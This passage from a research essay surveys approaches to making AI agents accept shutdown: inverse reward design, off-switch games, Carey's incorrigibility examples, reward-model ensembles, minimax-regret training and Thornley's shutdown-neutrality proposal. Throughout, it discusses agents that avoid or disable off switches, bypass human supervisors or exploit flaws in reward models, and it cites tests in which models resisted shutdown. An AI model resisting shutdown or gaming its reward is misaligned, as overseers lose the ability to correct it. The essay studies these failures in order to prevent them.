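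As evidence for a prior over learned rewards, the sample is also smaller than the number of runs suggests. Running one model hundreds of times on the same prompt measures precisely how that model responds to that prompt, but it still provides only one example of what training produces. Thirteen models therefore provide at most thirteen examples, and effectively fewer if companies train on similar text with similar methods. The models that resisted shutdown most date from 2025, and their makers have since released more capable ones, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems.

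None of these tests meets the conditions of Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. The theorem applies to states unrelated to training, but a language model asked to shut down has already read many descriptions of machines being switched off and been trained extensively to follow instructions. If the rewards for each new prompt were unrelated to those for other prompts, as they are in the theorem's shuffling, rewording the request would have been as likely to increase resistance as to reduce it, but every clarification reduced it in the results Thorstad reports.

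## Can an agent act safely while unsure which reward is right?

The mail robot that was unsure between the up reward and the down reward stayed on the landing, where it would be rewarded under either one. Engineers could try to build this hesitation into an agent by having it keep track of every reward that its training leaves possible. They would choose the agent's prior, which is the probability it initially gives each reward, whereas an analyst predicting what a finished agent will do can't choose it. An agent that relies on a badly chosen prior can be as dangerous as one that is certain of the wrong goal.

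### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward function its designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. For example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. She never thinks of lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it. A robot using inverse reward design is given the environments Alice had in mind and can infer that a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in those environments, so she may have wanted that penalty.

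The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it works well in training:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return in training of a robot following the stated reward).

The number β measures how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate probabilities for the true reward. If training contains no lava, its probabilities for the lava penalty stay the same as in its prior.

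Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should treat two reward functions as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in training. Krakovna and Kramar make a similar equal-probability assumption, but they use it to predict what training produces. The former is a rule for what a robot should guard against, so it can be useful even if training favours some rewards over others, though its main drawback is unnecessary caution.

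Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make a robot cautious. Suppose reaching a target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the detour takes eight.

| Reward for stepping on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 16 | 2 |
| Average of the three | 6 | 2 |
| Worst of the three | −4 | 2 |

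A robot that maximises its average return crosses the lava, just as it would if it were certain lava was worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour. Whether this keeps the robot safe depends on which rewards its prior includes. If the lowest lava reward it considers is −3, the direct route's worst-case return is 3, which is higher than the detour's, so the robot crosses the lava.

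The researchers tested inverse reward design in a small grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers, whose typical values depended on the terrain. Robots using inverse reward design touched lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally, even without a lava detector. The task was much harder for every method when the stated reward relied on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

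In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. The stated reward could have depended on either sensor. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors registered as a target. The ambiguity is the same as in the example of the mail and the blue door, and the robot handled it without anyone telling it which feature mattered.

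These were simple problems, and the method has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on the method, describes cautious planning as favoring actions whose reward varies little across the candidates, and lists comparison with a baseline as one way to do this.

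### What counts as the safe option

That baseline matters a great deal for shutdown, because adding a constant to one candidate reward can change which option has the best worst case, even if all runs last equally long. Suppose a robot considers two rewards, and staying on is 5 better than shutting down under one and 5 worse under the other.

| Reference point | Worst case of staying on | Worst case of shutting down | Choice |
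|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down is worth 0 under both rewards | −5 | 0 | shut down |
| Staying on is worth 0 under both rewards | 0 | −5 | stay on |

The two rows describe the same preferences. In general, a worst-case planner picks the option that serves as its reference point unless another option is better under every reward it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem with route choices and compared three reference points. The average behaviour seen in training worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. For an agent that spent all its training switched on, that reference point might well favour staying on.

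### The off-switch game

An agent could also ask a human before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot with three options. It can act at once, bypassing its human supervisor, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but it doesn't know whether the action's value to the human, U, is positive or negative.

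A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the larger of U and 0, so neither of its other options can do better. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better.

The advantage of waiting can be tiny if the robot is confident. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1. Waiting is worth 0.083 more than acting at once if the standard deviation is 1, 0.004 more if it is 0.5, and 0.000002 more if it is 0.25. With a standard deviation of 0.25, even a very small penalty for delay would make the robot act without asking.

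Human error has the same effect. Consider a simple version of the game in which the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the human judges wrongly with probability e. Acting at once is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the robot waits, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e.

Waiting is better than acting at once if p is below 1 − e, and better than switching off if p is above e. The table is for a human who is wrong 10% of the time.

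| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait | Switch off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.9 | −0.05 | 0 | switch off |
| 50% | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | wait |
| 85% | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0 | wait |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | act at once |

In the last row, the robot can use Bayes' rule to predict that its probability that the action is good would fall from 95% to 68% if the human pressed the switch. It would still think the human was probably mistaken, so it has no reason to give the human the chance to press it.

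Sometimes this is the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot with normally distributed beliefs, they show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess),

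where μ is the mean of the robot's belief and σ² its variance. Engineers can increase the first term by making the robot less certain. But in their simulations the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty cost more when it had more actions to choose from.

Thorstad argues that this mechanism should make agents easier to shut down than formal results suggest. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when asked. A request to shut down is likewise evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, and an agent that considers this evidence may then want to shut down. The simple game supports his argument if a bad action does much more harm than a good action does good. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 1, and the human is still wrong 10% of the time, the robot acts without asking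 only if it is more than 99.89% sure that the action is good. But this requires the robot to count the human's catastrophe as a loss. If every reward it considers gives that outcome a value of zero, an urgent warning won't change its choice.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that differences in what the human and the robot know can give the robot new reasons to disable its switch. Suppose both are rational and want the same thing, but only the robot can tell whether a software update is harmless, worth 1, or risky. Only the human can tell whether a risky update would help, worth 2, or do damage, worth −3. All four combinations are equally likely. If the robot always asks, the human has to refuse every update on days when a risky one would do damage, including the harmless ones, and the average value is 0.75. The best arrangement is for the robot to install harmless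 updates without asking, which bypasses the human half the time, and to ask only about risky ones. The average is then 1.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that guarantee correct shutdown for an assistant that learns what the human wants. For example, the human must never request shutdown unnecessarily, and the assistant must know what the human has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human is imperfectly rational, and asks whether designers could use knowledge about people to choose priors that favour deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot can learn about U only from the human's use of the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

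### When the agent's prior is wrong

The off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake, and that mistake may be in the robot's model of what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses games to show what happens when that model is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot chooses between an action worth 1 to the human and an action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The second action is therefore worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

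In 10% of cases, the robot's programmers have made a sign error, and it calculates 2 + 52θ. That robot takes the second action whatever the human recommends, because it expects at least 2. In the 5% of cases where θ is also 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No human strategy can make up for this, since the most anyone can gain is 2. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects no gain from using it.

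Carey then tried several repairs.

| Repair | What the faulty robot does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction | Shuts down when told to | The human can get 0.9 on average |
| The same, but the robot can avoid places where the human can shut it down | Avoids those places | Average loss |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a correct robot | 0 |
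| Make shutting down worth as much as continuing, when avoiding the button costs a little | Allows shutdown | The human can get 0.9 on average |
| The same, when avoiding the button brings a small gain | Avoids the button | Average loss |

Carey says that a trivial change to his examples would produce the same problems from a wrong prior. We can calculate how wrong it would have to be. Suppose the reward formula is correct and the human picks an action at random 1% of the time, and therefore the wrong one 0.5% of the time. A recommendation to take the safe action then multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 0.995/0.005 = 199. The robot still takes the risky action if its updated probability that θ is 1 is below 1/52, which requires a prior probability below about 1 in 10,000. A robot that started at 1 in 1,000 would take the safe action.

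So a moderately wrong prior can be harmless, but the human's advice is useless if the prior rules out the true reward. Carey doubts that designers could include everything that might matter in a prior. He prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on only one small, verified part of the system working correctly.

In *Off-switching not guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) makes two further objections. An agent might not value learning what people want, and an agent that does value it might still not learn their actual preferences. The worst-case planner of inverse reward design is meant to make a robot careful, but it shows how an agent could fail to value learning. In the simple game with a 10% error rate, waiting is worth 0.9 if the action is good and −0.1 if it is bad. If switching off is the reference point, switching off scores 0 and waiting has a worst case of −0.1, so the planner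 switches itself off without asking. If acting is the reference point, acting scores 0 and waiting again has a worst case of −0.1, so the planner acts without asking.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising one discounted sum of rewards can't meet every standard requirement for accepting correction across all environments where it can switch off, tamper with its own reward or cause a catastrophe. It proposes several rewards instead, in strict order of priority, so that the task reward counts only after the safety rewards have ruled out dangerous actions. This makes the prior over task rewards less important, but the safety rewards still have to be right in states that no one has tested.

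### Reward models that agree on familiar cases

Chatbot engineers do not usually list possible rewards, but they can get something similar by training several reward models on the same human judgements, each from a different random start. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar answers could give very different scores to the answers of a chatbot trained to get high scores from one of them. The human judgements therefore underdetermined the reward used in training.

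An *ensemble* combines the scores of several models, for example by taking the lowest. An answer that exploits a flaw in one model then gets a low score from another. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better than single models, particularly when the members had been pretrained separately (pretraining is initial training on large amounts of text). But ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores for bad behaviour, because all the members sometimes made the same error.

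Adding more models to the ensemble doesn't solve this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five reward models overrates a bad answer 20% of the time, and the ensemble takes the lowest score. If the errors are independent, all five overrate the same answer about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But if half of each model's errors come from a misleading pattern in the shared training data, all five overrate it at least 10% of the time, and so would five hundred models. A chatbot that tries many answers and keeps the one with the highest score will soon find such an answer.

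An ensemble represents only the rewards that training finds, so it inherits training's inductive bias and misses any ambiguity that all its members resolve the same way. For example, Langosco and colleagues' maze agents preferred yellow gems to red diagonal lines across random starts, so an ensemble of them would have agreed on yellow and given no warning. Inverse reward design would have kept "go to diagonal lines" as a candidate if its designers had included shape among the features, though an ensemble doesn't need such a list.

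### Training where the goals disagree

Engineers can also try to make training distinguish between the goals. Ordinary training maximises an agent's average return, so the agent loses little by pursuing the wrong goal if the goals rarely require different actions. Suppose one CoinRun level in 10,000 has the coin away from the end. An agent that always runs to the end misses 10 points in that level and averages only 0.001 points less than a perfect agent. Training may stop before it corrects such a small loss.

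*Regret* is the difference between the best achievable return in a level and the agent's return there. Minimax-regret training aims to minimize the agent's largest regret across levels. The agent that runs to the end has a regret of 10 in the rare level, however rare that level is. A second program can search for levels with high regret and train the agent on them.

Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that an agent can misgeneralise its goal even if its average return is nearly optimal, but not if it is close to the minimax-regret optimum. In grid worlds, agents trained with existing regret-based methods misgeneralised less than agents trained on random levels, though these methods didn't always find the minimax-regret solution.

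Unlike inverse reward design, this approach doesn't make the agent uncertain. It requires the designers to have a correct reward and a set of possible environments that includes those where wrong goals lead to bad behaviour, such as a level where the coin has been moved. If the program can't generate a level with an off switch, a tendency to resist shutdown causes no regret in training, so training doesn't correct it. If it can, the result depends on whether the designers' reward values compliance correctly.

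### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead tries to make an agent safe to shut down even if it has learned the wrong goal. His paper *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems about why this is difficult. Roughly, agents that prefer the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. And the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

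He proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions until shutdown. Such an agent prefers delivering ten letters in an hour to five in an hour, but has no preference between either of these and delivering twenty letters in two hours. When it can choose how long to run, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

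If an agent compares only trajectories of the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change its choices. Ambiguity about that constant therefore no longer affects whether the agent shuts down. Even if its goal is wrong in other ways, the agent still has no reason to resist shutdown under this proposal.

The agent must also still lack a preference when one option improves slightly. In Carey's example, an agent indifferent between continuing and shutting down avoided the button as soon as avoiding it brought a small gain. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*, in which the agent prefers neither option and a small improvement to one doesn't make the agent prefer it. An agent with a preferential gap between an hour's work and two hours' work still chooses at random if someone adds one letter to the longer option.

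Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tested a training reward for this purpose on simple agents. The agent collects coins in a grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times, and the reward for each coin is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/m) × (coin's value ÷ the most it could collect in a run of that length).

Here i is the number of the current run, n is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, m is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in all four previous runs. Choosing short again multiplies the reward for that run by 0.9² = 0.81, and choosing long multiplies it by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. Because the grid looks the same in every run, the agent does best by choosing a length at random.

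*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to neural networks. On new grids, the agents collected 11% more of the coins available in their chosen time than conventionally trained agents with one standard training algorithm, and 18% more with another. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choices helped prevent overfitting.

They also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written choices between short and long runs, with good and bad options at each length. On new tasks, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's fell from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost never chose the worse option of a given length.

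In a harder test, the models could give up some of their score to influence when shutdown happened. For example, one option might give equal chances of a short run worth 10 and a long run worth 20, for an average of 15. Another might give a 10% chance of a short run worth 9 and a 90% chance of a long run worth 18, for an average of 17.1. An agent that maximises its average score takes the second option. A *neutral* agent, one that never gives up score to change how long it runs, takes the first, because the second is worth less at either length. The models had not seen choices like this in training.

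| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% → 30% | 59% → 0.6% |
| Llama | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The change carried over to a new kind of problem, which is evidence that training taught more than the answers to one type of question. But an agent that samples its actions would still influence shutdown fairly often. If it had a 30% chance of doing so at each of ten independent opportunities, it would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once. In control tests, Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so gave better results at every length, so it had learned something broader than the intended rule.

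The proposal therefore doesn't need a correct prior over the agent's goals, but training must produce neutrality that holds in states the agent didn't visit during training. Many policies fit the 2,048 training choices but treat a real off switch differently. Thornley expects neutrality to generalise well because it is a simple condition and engineers can reward it accurately by observing how long a run lasts. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves a comparison with other conditions to future work.

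Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents much less useful. He compares a neutral agent to someone who argues against paying taxes because, whether or not they are jailed, they would be better off having kept the money. That person ignores how paying affects whether they go to jail. The neutral agent likewise does its best in whatever time it has, but ignores that it could get more time. If a short run allows it to collect 2 coins and a long one 100, it averages 51, while an ordinary agent gets 100. If there are ten possible lengths and only the longest is worth much, it gets about a tenth of what it could.

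The 11% and 18% improvements measure performance relative to the best possible at the length the agent chose, so they don't answer this. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* notes that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. It cites Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, and describes a plan to test it.

How much performance a neutral agent loses depends on how much control it has over its own running time. If its operators decide when it stops, it can work as hard as any other agent until they stop it. But if a flat battery counted as the end of its trajectory, a neutral mail robot would have no reason to give up a few deliveries to recharge. Its engineers would have to make recharging automatic or define trajectory length so that only a deliberate shutdown ends a trajectory.
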